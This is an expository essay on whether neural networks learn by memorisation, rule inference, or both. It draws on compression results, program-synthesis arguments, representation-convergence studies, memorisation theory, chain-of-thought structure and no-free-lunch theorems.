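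Arithmetic coding gets very close to the ideal length. The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, and keeps the part for the actual token. The sender divides that part the same way for the second token, and so on. If the model gave the first two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the remaining interval has a width of 1/8, and specifying a number inside it takes about 3 bits. The receiver repeats the divisions and recovers each token by checking which part contains the number.

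Conversely, any compressor can be turned into a predictor by assigning each continuation the probability 2^(−b), where b is the number of bits it adds to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, to generate new data this way.

"Language Modeling Is Compression" used Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of grey image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The model reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it had to pick up the regularities of each piece from the earlier bytes in that piece. This is hard to explain if the model only stores and blends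 passages of text.

But good compression doesn't require a model of how the data came about. Gzip reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size by abbreviating repeated strings, without any model of how people write encyclopaedias. Better compression shows that a model has captured more of the regularity in the data, but not whether it did so with one rule or many small correlations.

### Paying for the weights

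Chinchilla's figures also leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decompress the file. Solomonoff's method gives longer programs less weight, so a fair comparison has to count the size of the network. Delétang and colleagues did this for Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. It compressed the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but its parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the parameters included, the total was 1,408.9% of the original size.

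A network with only 3.2 million parameters did far better on this measure. Delétang and colleagues trained it on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file, and it compressed the whole file to 17.7% of its original size, counting the network's weights. LZMA2, the better of the two general-purpose compressors they tested, reached 23.0%. So on a gigabyte of text, a network can save more space than its weights take up. But it had learned something narrow, and its output on the image patches was more than twice as large as the input.

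One gigabyte is a harsh test for Llama 2, which learned from far more text. If a 14-gigabyte model compressed 8 terabytes, its weights would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the ratio of compressed to original size. Delétang and colleagues conclude that dataset size limits how large a model is worth having, just as it limits how long a rule is worth writing down.

Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training script. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the untrained network's poor predictions. Both sides then train on that batch, which keeps their weights identical, and the sender encodes the next batch with the slightly better network. The total message length is the length of the script plus the losses along the way. Delétang and colleagues note that very large networks compress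 better under this scheme, but they did not use it because it requires training the model during both encoding and decoding.

The two ways of counting measure different things. A short prequential code length means that a network learned quickly, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, but the final weights could still hold a large, disorganised collection of facts. Finding out whether the weights contain something compact requires compressing them. Ordinary compressors are little help. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip and LZMA2 reduced the weights of a 38-million-parameter network only to 92.2% and 89.1% of their original size. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* describes a complexity measure based on lossy compression, which can discard detail. In small networks that first memorised their training data and later generalised perfectly, this measure rose and then fell.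 The rule-inference view predicts such a fall, but so far the evidence for it comes from toy problems.

### Sutskever's argument from compression

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known case for linking these ideas to deep learning in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He wanted to explain why training a network on one objective, such as predicting raw text, makes it better at other tasks that people care about. He presented the work as old, and The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported that he chose it partly because he could not discuss much of OpenAI's current research.

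His argument, which survives in a rough transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, concerns two files, X and Y. Write C(X) for the size of X after compression. A good enough compressor should do at least as well on the two files joined together as on each separately:

C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y).

Any saving from compressing files X and Y together comes from structure they share. If X is a large body of English text and Y a large body of French text, a very good compressor would exploit any simple relation between the two languages. A learner that has compressed X well can therefore use what it found to predict Y.

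The ideal compressor replaces a file with the shortest program that outputs it. It can never do much worse than any other compressor, because the other compressor's code together with its compressed file is itself a program that outputs the original. Sutskever argued that neural networks are small computers, so gradient descent over their weights is a search over programs, and larger networks should come closer to the ideal.

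Sutskever admitted that this still involved a lot of hand-waving, and that much of what GPT models do can be explained without it, since a model of the conditional distribution of text will continue patterns. He therefore pointed to a 2020 OpenAI experiment that trained networks to predict the next pixel of an image. Networks that predicted pixels better also developed internal features more useful for classifying images, and the best reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. On ImageNet, a larger collection, it nearly matched the best methods of the time that learned without labels.

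The experiment supports the claim that prediction produces useful features, but Hasson and colleagues would expect that too, since a network that fits images closely has to represent how images vary. The inequality holds for ideal compressors, and Sutskever offered only an analogy to support the idea that gradient descent resembles one. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* recounts that someone raised a difference between the two in the questions after the talk. The order of the data affects what a neural network learns, but it doesn't affect Kolmogorov complexity.

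### Deep learning as program synthesis

Furman states the same idea more fully and carefully in a January 2026 essay. He proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. He doesn't claim the idea is original, and says such views are common at leading AI companies but much less common among machine-learning researchers in general.

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which works on only a few inputs. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that could take in everything at once might be a lookup table. Every neural network is composed of simple units, so even a network that has learned nothing has this structure. Furman compares the untrained network to a chip with a generic grid of logic components, which an engineer can configure into many different circuits. He thinks training configures the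 network in a similar way. On his account, training is a general search because networks can represent practically any efficient computation, and the search works because something in training favours simple solutions.

A reader, Artemy, objected that a network with its weights is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have the same length, namely the number of weights times the bits per weight. Training therefore can't favor shorter programs, and the claim must be that it favors simple functions. Furman replied that there is a level between the weights and the function they compute. A network with many dead units, which never respond to anything, does the work of a smaller network, so its "effective program" is shorter than its list of weights. Two networks can also compute the same function by different means and then change differently under further training.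 The distinction is reasonable but difficult to test without a way to measure the length of an effective program.

Another commenter, who had a doctorate from a program-synthesis lab, at first thought the essay made only the familiar point that programs are functions, so learning a program is a kind of curve fitting. Furman agreed that this point is nearly trivial, but his own claim was that training a deep network resembles Solomonoff induction, which is surprising if true. Evidence for the trivial claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the surprising one. Finding that a network computes something in steps shows that it contains a program in Furman's sense, but showing that training produced that program because it was simple requires further evidence.

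The same commenter complained that "program synthesis" has been the name of a different field for about 60 years. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys a current branch of that field, in which the learned functions are explicit programs with symbolic building blocks, often combined with neural components. A person can read such a program directly, which nobody can do with the weights of a language model. The essay made sense to the commenter once they replaced the term with "Solomonoff induction", and they then asked what else networks could be doing. They expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest.

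### Too many dimensions

Furman's main direct evidence comes from networks whose workings researchers have decoded, such as small ones trained on modular addition. Such clear cases are rare, so he adds three indirect arguments. The first concerns the number of parameters a network needs.

A well-known theorem states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units. For an arbitrary function, however, "enough" is an impossible number. To approximate every function of d variables to within an error ε, a method needs on the order of

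ε^(−d/r)

parameters, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ten variables require about 10^5 parameters, and a hundred variables require about 10^50. An image has thousands of variables. Networks with far fewer parameters handle images well, so the functions they learn must be special in some way.

Furman thinks they are special because they break down into simple steps. Suppose a function of 100 variables combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. This takes 99 pieces with two inputs each. By the same formula, each piece needs about 10 parameters, or about 1,000 if it has to be a hundred times more accurate so that errors don't build up. The total is then about 100,000 parameters instead of 10^50. Mathematicians have also found functions that deep networks can represent compactly but shallow ones can represent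 only with exponentially many units, and these tend to be functions computed step by step.

The argument rules out the idea that networks succeed by filling a high-dimensional space with stored values. Furman acknowledges that it doesn't establish that the special structure is a program. If natural images vary in only ten or so ways, which would fit Mitra's explanation, the formula gives about 10^5 parameters without assuming any steps or rules. Both explanations could be true of the same data. The formula also doesn't address the gap between what a network can represent and what training will find.

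Furman's second argument is about the experiment with shuffled labels. He says that a short program exists for the real labels, and a bias towards simplicity leads training to it. No short program exists for shuffled labels, so the network has to store them. This explanation fits the result, but it relies on the bias it is meant to support, and Hasson and colleagues explained the same result by the structure of the world. Artemy added that generalisation depends on the choice of architecture and on tricks such as training on altered copies of images. A universal bias towards simplicity would not obviously predict this dependence, so measurements of the bias itself would be better evidence.

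### What separately trained networks share

The third argument is that networks trained separately end up alike. Furman notes that a simple linear transformation can often map the internal activity of one image network onto that of another with a different architecture. If many networks reach similar solutions, he reasons, there may be one objectively good solution to find, just as engineers in different traditions may each have invented the arch. He also mentions CLIP, which places images and their captions close together in a shared space, but CLIP is a poor example because it is trained to do this.

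In 2024 Huh and colleagues named the idea of convergence the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. Much of the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure it.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons networks can seem more alike than they are. First, some measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among items at once give higher scores when layers have more units, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. They corrected for both by shuffling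 which caption went with which image, repeating the full comparison, and counting only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled results.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Before the correction, one standard global measure correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. They also tested a local measure, which counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours among the images are also among its ten nearest among the captions. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. The networks' representations were similar in which items are close to each other but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and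 colleagues think this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

Researchers still disagree about how to read such results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but concedes that similarity is linked to performance only when it is measured by shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks converge on relations among items but not on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports a finding by Koepke and colleagues that, as the set of items grows, agreement between vision and language models falls sharply if the number of neighbours stays fixed but remains stable if that number grows in proportion. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items, but the closest 0.001% of a million. The models seem to agree much more about which items are roughly close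 than about which are closest.

Even the surviving evidence of convergence, that separately trained networks represent the same cases as close to each other, doesn't clearly favour either side. Learners that predict by similarity also depend on which cases are close, and two of them trained on similar data would probably match in the same way. Convergence is good evidence that networks pick up real structure in the world. But shared neighbours don't show that separately trained networks perform the same computation, which researchers would need to show to support rule inference in particular.

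### Short rules that training cannot find

Furman calls his proposal a hypothesis and names two large gaps in it. The first is that programs are discrete but weights vary continuously. Weights that implement one program can change smoothly into weights that implement another, with no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. Nobody has defined a "space of programs" that would solve this. The second gap is that nobody has explained how gradient descent could favour short programs over long ones. Furman hopes for help from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that studies directions in which the weights can change without affecting what the network computes.

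Furman's exchange with readers also produced a case where the comparison with Solomonoff induction definitely fails. A pseudorandom function is a short program whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random numbers, and modern cryptography relies on such functions. Solomonoff induction would soon predict one correctly, because the program is short. Gradient descent can't learn one in any practical amount of time, because that would break the cryptography. Furman accepts this and concludes that a theory of deep learning must account for how training moves through the weights, including how what a network learns early affects what it learns later.

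Much simpler rules cause similar trouble. Suppose an input has 100 bits and the correct output indicates whether five particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. Specifying which five bits matter takes only about 26 bits, so the rule is very short. A commenter noted that a standard network needs roughly n^k steps to learn such a rule, where n is the number of input bits and k the number that matter, which gives 10^10 steps here. If twenty bits matter instead of five, the description grows to about 69 bits, but the number of steps grows to 10^40.

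So a rule's length is a poor guide to whether training will find it. Furman argues that if deep learning resembles Solomonoff induction, there is no reason in principle to expect a hard limit to what larger networks can learn. These examples are such limits, although it is unclear how many practical problems resemble them. The rule-inference view is more plausible if it claims only that training finds compact rules it can reach in stages, each of which improves the predictions. The same commenter recalled an experiment with images in which the answer depended on combining several simple judgements in this odd-or-even way. Networks trained only on the final answer stopped learning at about four judgements. When researchers also supplied the correct answer to each judgement, the networks could handle up to twenty.

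## The case that networks do both, by degrees

Learning English past tenses takes both rules and memorization. Someone who knows the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" can form the past tense of a verb they have never seen, but the same rule would turn "go" into "goed", so they have to memorize "went". On the mixed view, neural networks learn much of their training data this way, memorizing what they can't derive and deriving the rest. Some proponents have begun to calculate how much memorization and how much rule learning to expect.

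Researchers have argued about this example since 1986, when David Rumelhart and colleagues trained an early network to produce past tenses. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports that the network had modest success, scoring about 67% on verb stems. Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 that its systematic errors showed a single mechanism couldn't handle both regular and irregular verbs. Work from 2019 found that newer networks still matched people's judgements of made-up verbs only weakly, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. This is evidence against these networks as models of speakers, who also match patterns, but a single network might still hold both a rule and its exceptions.

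Some exceptions can also cause many more errors than others. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) examines networks that learned Japanese past tenses. One irregular subtype made up less than 1% of the data but accounted for 30–43% of the remaining errors. Removing only that subtype improved performance on new verbs more than removing every irregular verb did, so keeping the other irregular verbs apparently helped.

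What counts as an exception depends on the learner. English speakers get "walks" from "walk" by adding an s. But a language model may receive the two forms of a common verb as separate tokens, and nothing in the tokens shows that the words share letters. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the model therefore has to memorise the pairs for hundreds of common verbs, much as people memorise "is" and "are".

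### Why rare cases have to be stored

The experiment with shuffled labels showed that networks can memorise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on much real data they must memorise to predict as well as possible.

His argument starts from the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles and in many settings, so some kinds will appear only once in a dataset of n photographs. If the learner can't work out the label of such a photograph from the other examples, it can either store the label or ignore it. Storing it is useless if the kind is so rare that it never turns up again, but helps with future photographs if the kind makes up about 1/n of the total. The learner can't tell which is true from a single example, so the best policy is to store every such label, including those of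 outliers and some that are wrong.

Feldman proves a lower bound on the cost of not doing so. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-offs the learner gets wrong).

Here τ is the average frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. He works through a case with 50,000 draws from 50,000 items, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the draws are items that appear only once, and τ is about 0.47/n, where n is the number of draws. A learner that fits none of these items loses 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points of accuracy, and about 7 after allowing for lucky guesses among ten possible labels. The lowest possible error is about 15%, so failing to memorise these items raises the error by nearly half.

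Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the trained network. Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds noise, which may explain part of the loss. Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang give more direct evidence. The memorised images they identified in standard datasets were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers, and correctly labelled but unusual ones. Networks trained without these images were significantly less accurate. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made networks much less accurate on the test image.

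He counts a label as memorised if the network gets it right after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without it. This includes examples that help with others, since one stored photograph of a rare bird can help the network label the next. His argument doesn't require the network to learn any rule. It also works for a learner that copies the label of the nearest training example, so someone who holds the brute-force view can accept all of it. If a rule does supply the label, the network doesn't need to store it. The rare Japanese subtype is a better example of the long tail than English irregular verbs, many of which are among the most common verbs.

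### Rules and facts in one network

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) sets up a task that requires both generalization and memorization, and scores each separately. Each input is a list of d random numbers. A "teacher" multiplies each number by its own fixed weight, adds up the results, and labels the input +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A share 1 − ε of the training examples are labeled by this rule. The remaining share ε are "facts", labeled by coin toss. Nothing in the training data marks which examples are which.

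The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the teacher. The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training data that the learner gets wrong. If there are 1,000 training examples and ε is 0.1, about 100 of the examples are facts, and about 50 of those agree with the teacher by chance. A learner that had found only the teacher's weights would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of about 50%. A lookup table that guesses on new inputs would have a generalisation error of about 50% and a memorisation error of zero.

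The learner cannot tell the facts from wrong labels, which statisticians would usually call noise. But the examiner wants the learner to reproduce the facts, just as someone who asks for the capital of France wants "Paris" and not a plausible French name.

A linear learner, with one weight per input number like the teacher, can't get both errors low. Weights that match the teacher's get half the facts wrong, and changing them to suit the facts spoils the rule. Kernel machines can do better because they have spare capacity. For this task, the theory needs only a simple kernel,

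K = aρ + bρ²,

where ρ measures the similarity of two inputs. It is about 1 when an input is compared with itself, and typically around 1/√d in size for two unrelated inputs. If d is 2,500, unrelated inputs have a ρ of about 0.02 in size and a ρ² of about 0.0004. The first term lets thousands of faint similarities add up to an estimate of the teacher's rule. The second term is practically zero unless the input is one of the training examples, so the learner can use it to correct its answer there without disturbing its answers elsewhere. These corrections resemble the thin spikes in Belkin, Hsu and Mitra's averaging method, except that here the spikes hold information that somebody wants.

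Regularisation controls how much of this capacity the learner uses. It adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, and the penalty's strength is written λ. When λ is close to zero, any kernel with b above zero recalls every fact. As λ rises, the corrections become too expensive and the learner starts to forget facts. Its estimate of the rule may improve at first, because the random labels distort it less. With the squared-error loss, there is one ratio of b to a at which the learner can recall every fact and still learn the rule as well as any kernel of this type can:

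b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

The ratio is 0.94 if 10% of the labels are facts and 5.28 if half of them are. With a smaller ratio, the learner has to forget some facts to learn the rule as well as possible. With a larger one, it keeps all the facts but learns the rule less well. The model therefore makes precise the claim that the data determine the proportions of storing facts and learning the rule.

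Even the best kernel learns the rule slowly. With the squared-error loss, multiplying the number of examples by 100 eventually cuts its generalisation error by a factor of 10, whereas the best possible method would cut it by a factor of 100. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn at the faster rate and also recall the facts.

Farné and colleagues then tried a version of the task on photographs from CIFAR10. Cats were labelled +1 and dogs −1, while 1,228 cars in a training set of 6,144 images got random labels. They trained each network once, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer at many strengths of regularisation. A two-layer network whose first layer had stayed at its random starting values showed the familiar trade-off, as the best setting for new cats and dogs got a substantial fraction of the cars' labels wrong. Training the same network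 improved its accuracy on both. With a trained four-layer network the trade-off vanished, and the best setting for new cats and dogs still got every car's label right. They don't claim that depth alone made the difference, and they don't know how training produced such useful features.

I think this result shows less about rules than the model's name suggests. Cars look nothing like cats and dogs, so a network can easily separate the facts from the pattern, whereas nothing about the verb "go" marks it as irregular. Telling cats from dogs also isn't a rule in the sense that matters here. Hasson and colleagues would call it direct fit, and nothing in the experiment is evidence against that view.

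Farné and colleagues report that the idea for the model came from a conversation Zdeborová had with ChatGPT in 2025. ChatGPT attributed a similar model to a 2022 paper by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, who are real researchers in the field, but the paper doesn't exist. This is the kind of mistake one would expect from a network that has learned what references in a field look like but has not stored a fact that answers the question.

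### Reasoning as a chain of learned steps

The teacher's rule takes a single calculation, but most of what people call reasoning takes several steps. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, place pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning at opposite ends of a scale. A network's place on the scale depends on how much earlier text it needs to choose the next token. If the last few tokens are enough, it can learn each small step separately and chain them together. If the next token depends on everything written so far, the network has to rely on resemblances between whole passages, even though long passages rarely recur.

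Nadgir and colleagues describe the first case with a de Bruijn graph. If the last c tokens determine which tokens can come next, the graph has a point for every possible run of c tokens. An arrow, or edge, leads from one run to another wherever writing one more token turns the first into the second. With the tokens 0 and 1 and c = 2, the points are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Writing 1 after 01 leads to 11, and writing 0 leads to 10. Each point has two outgoing edges, so there are eight edges. A chain of thought is a path through the graph. To ensure every path ends, they keep only edges that lead forward from a starting point towards an answer.

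Such a graph can have far more paths than edges. Imagine a task with 40 stages and two possible states at each stage, where either state can follow either. It has only 156 edges but 2^40 paths, which is over a trillion. Nadgir and colleagues count a path as covered once each of its edges has appeared somewhere in the training samples. They prove that if the samples are random paths, the expected number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most

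(number of edges) / ε.

(This ε is unrelated to the share of facts.) In the 40-stage task, 156/0.05 = 3,120 samples are enough on average to cover 95% of the trillion paths. The proof works because an edge that lies on many paths soon turns up in a random sample, so an edge still unseen after many samples usually lies on few paths. The expected share of uncovered paths, summed over all samples, is at most the number of edges, and dividing that number by ε gives the bound.

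A network may not learn an edge even if its training data includes it, so they also trained small transformers, with about 800,000 parameters, on random paths. The number of samples needed grew in proportion to the number of edges. Some networks reproduced over 95% of all paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them. A path counted as reproduced if the network gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely. That standard is lenient, but a table of the whole paths seen in training still couldn't meet it.

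The individual steps may nevertheless be stored. Children learn to add in a similar way. They memorise the sums of single digits, with and without a carried 1, which makes 200 cases, and they learn to work from right to left. With that they can add numbers of any length. Whether a child who does this has a table or a rule isn't a very useful question, because the rule consists of using the table repeatedly. (Language models seem to do arithmetic with many overlapping heuristics instead.)

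Nadgir and colleagues next trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 50,000 equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some versions of the model wrote only the operations, for example "subtract 10 from both sides". Others also wrote the resulting equation at regular intervals. Each of these equations is a state, meaning it contains everything the later steps need.

| What the model wrote | Correct answers | Correct answers with wrong working |
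|---|---|---|
| Operations, with the new equation after each | 97.3% | none |
| Operations only | 58.7% | 16.6% |
| The answer only | 56.4% | not applicable |

Writing the operations without the equations was barely better than answering immediately. The same model also learned to answer questions about what characters in a story believe. It got 86.6% right when it wrote out the full state after every event, but 43.8% when it retold the story at similar length and noted only what had just changed. So the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

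Writing states more often also made the model easier to disrupt. The experimenters sometimes replaced its next operation with a random one, such as "add 5 to both sides", which doesn't change the solution but has to be undone. When they did this with 30% probability at each step, the model that wrote every equation got 190 answers right, and the one that wrote none got 428. In another test they inserted an equation from a different problem, and the model that wrote every equation tended to solve the new one. This is good evidence that it used what it had written. Its accuracy also dropped on problems with more than 12 operations, the most it had seen in training. The drop is somewhat at odds with another of their theorems, which says that short paths can be enough to cover every edge of much longer ones.

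Ordinary chains of thought have no labelled states, so Nadgir and colleagues tested two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, by letting them attend only to the question and the most recent tokens. The 14B model kept 75% of its usual accuracy with a window of 70 tokens on school mathematics, 400 on harder mathematics, and 900 on graduate-level science questions. Correct solutions averaged roughly 1,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens or more, respectively. With the same number of earlier tokens chosen at random, the model kept only 0%, 2% and 27% of its usual accuracy.

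However, the question stayed visible throughout, and a short window doesn't completely cut off older text, because the network's internal record of a recent token can carry information from tokens that have since left the window. I conclude that most of what these models need is in nearby text, which is a weaker claim than saying that they move from state to state as the graph describes.

One of their experiments counts against the view that networks find hidden rules. They divided each path into blocks of 4, 8 or 16 tokens and replaced the tokens in each block according to a fixed code for that block. With blocks of two, for instance, a code that turns 4 into 1 in the second block and leaves 2 alone changes 1324 into 1321. Every path used the same codes, so a learner that worked them out could recover the original graph without more data than before. With eight different tokens, each code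 takes only about 15 bits to state. The transformers didn't find the codes. The amount of data they needed grew with the number of edges in the relabelled graph, which has a separate copy of an edge for each block where it can appear. They learned this longer description even though a much shorter one was available. Larger networks might do better, but these small ones recombined steps only when the steps were plainly visible in the text.

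### What the view forbids

Stated generally, the mixed view rules out only a network that stores nothing and a network that never generalizes beyond its stored cases, and few people expected to find either.

The particular models do make claims that could prove false. Feldman proved that no learner can reach the best accuracy on long-tailed data without fitting the one-off examples, provided their labels can't be worked out from the rest. Farné and colleagues make the most precise prediction, that two kernels with the same a and b should have identical errors on both rules and facts. This held in their simulations with random inputs, but two matched kernels gave different results on CIFAR10 photographs. The general trade-off between recalling facts and learning the pattern still held for fixed kernels, but that is a much weaker claim.

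The degrees are also hard to measure. Feldman's definition scores each training example by the probability that the network gets it right after training on it, minus the probability that the network gets it right when that example is left out of training. On the table of 49 sums modulo 7, a lookup table that fills missing cells at random scores 6/7 on every cell, and a learner that has the rule scores 0. The average score over a dataset is, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A network that gets 100% on its training data and 80% on new data therefore has an average score of about 0.2.

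But the heuristic that subtracts 7 at most once also scores 0 on every cell, so the score doesn't distinguish a heuristic from the generating rule. It also fails for text that appears many times in the training data. A language model trained without one copy of a famous poem could still recite it from the other copies, so the score would be close to zero even though the model has plainly stored the poem. Calculating the score exactly also requires retraining the network without each example in turn, which is impractical for a large language model. Even for images, Feldman and Zhang used an approximation that required less computation.

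The memorisation error in the Rules-and-Facts model avoids these problems only because its designers decided which labels were facts. Nobody has such a list for a natural language, and it isn't clear that anyone could write one. The Spanish verb "poner" ("to put") has the irregular form "pongo" ("I put"), but the same altered stem appears throughout the present subjunctive, and other verbs share the pattern. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes earlier networks that learned to reproduce this pattern, and the frequency of such verbs in training was crucial. One could call the pattern a minor rule or a large group of related exceptions. Nadgir and colleagues have a similar difficulty, acknowledging that it is hard to quantify how much de Bruijn structure real chains of thought contain.

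## Inductive bias: why training picks one solution among many

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 can continue with either 32 or 31. Most people choose 32, because each number is twice the last. We get 31 by counting the pieces of a disc when every two points on its edge are joined by a straight line and no three lines cross at the same spot inside. One point gives 1 piece, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8, five give 16, and six give 31. We can't tell from the first five numbers which rule produced them. More numbers wouldn't help in general, because there is always another rule that agrees with every number so far and differs on the next.

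The philosopher Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in 1954 by inventing the colour word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who extends the green pattern expects emeralds first examined after that date to be green, while someone who extends the grue pattern expects them to be blue. Goodman's point, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, is that even a guarantee that past patterns will continue wouldn't tell us which pattern to continue.

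A learner's inductive bias includes whatever makes it expect green. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts Tom Mitchell's 1980 proof that a learner without inductive bias cannot outperform memorisation. Explaining what a network learns therefore requires looking at its bias as well as its data.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that no bias is better than any other. Suppose that each morning someone predicts whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three others, and three mistakes in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is wrong half the time, including one that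 always predicts the opposite of what happened before.

David Wolpert, who proved theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, picking the method that did best on held-out data is no more justified than picking the one that did worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the argument to two scientists who choose between algorithms in different ways, and finds no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

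The theorem's weak point is that it averages over all eight histories as if they were equally likely. On that assumption, the third day is tasty half the time whatever happened on the first two, so the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the theorem makes learners equal only in a universe where nobody can learn anything. Wolpert replied to critics that anyone who assumes a universe more favorable to learning must justify that assumption, but he gave no good reason for his own. A weaker result still holds, which is that every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every learner therefore needs a bias, which may or may not suit our world.

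Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give evidence that the data people care about differ greatly from Wolpert's average case. If all datasets were equally likely, almost none could be compressed. The chance of shortening a random string by 20 bits is less than one in half a million. But they used trained networks to compress the labels of many real datasets, and the result was usually much shorter than the original labels, even counting the size of the network. They conclude that the no free lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to design models. This seems right as a reply to Wolpert's stronger claim, but it leaves open which features of real data a network's bias matches.

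### Capacity explains very little

Statistical learning theory looked for the answer in capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. If a class is too rigid to fit arbitrary labels but one of its models fits the real ones, the fit is unlikely to be luck, so that model will probably do well on new data. The experiment with shuffled labels ruled out this explanation for deep networks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR10's ten classes of photographs, using either the real labels or random ones.

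| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training images | Real labels: new images | Random labels: training images | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolution | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

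Zhang and colleagues trained a network to fit 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Random labels didn't slow training much. Networks learned images of pure noise faster than randomly labelled photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same thing do.

These figures come from networks trained without explicit regularisation, that is, without deliberate measures against overfitting. Adding two such measures raised Inception's score on new images from 85.8% to 89.1%, so they help but are not the main reason it generalises. The network without convolution had the most parameters and also fitted its training images perfectly, yet it scored 33 points lower than Inception on new images. So neither the size of a network nor its fit to the training data determines how well it generalises.

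Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had picked up what pattern remained and fitted the noise, in the paper's words, "using brute-force". That is roughly what the mixed view would predict. According to *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023), networks tend to learn simple, general patterns first and do well on new data early in training, before they memorise the noise.

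*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists possible sources of a network's inductive bias, including its architecture, initial weights, optimisation algorithm and loss. Researchers have found evidence for several of these.

### Many weights, few common functions

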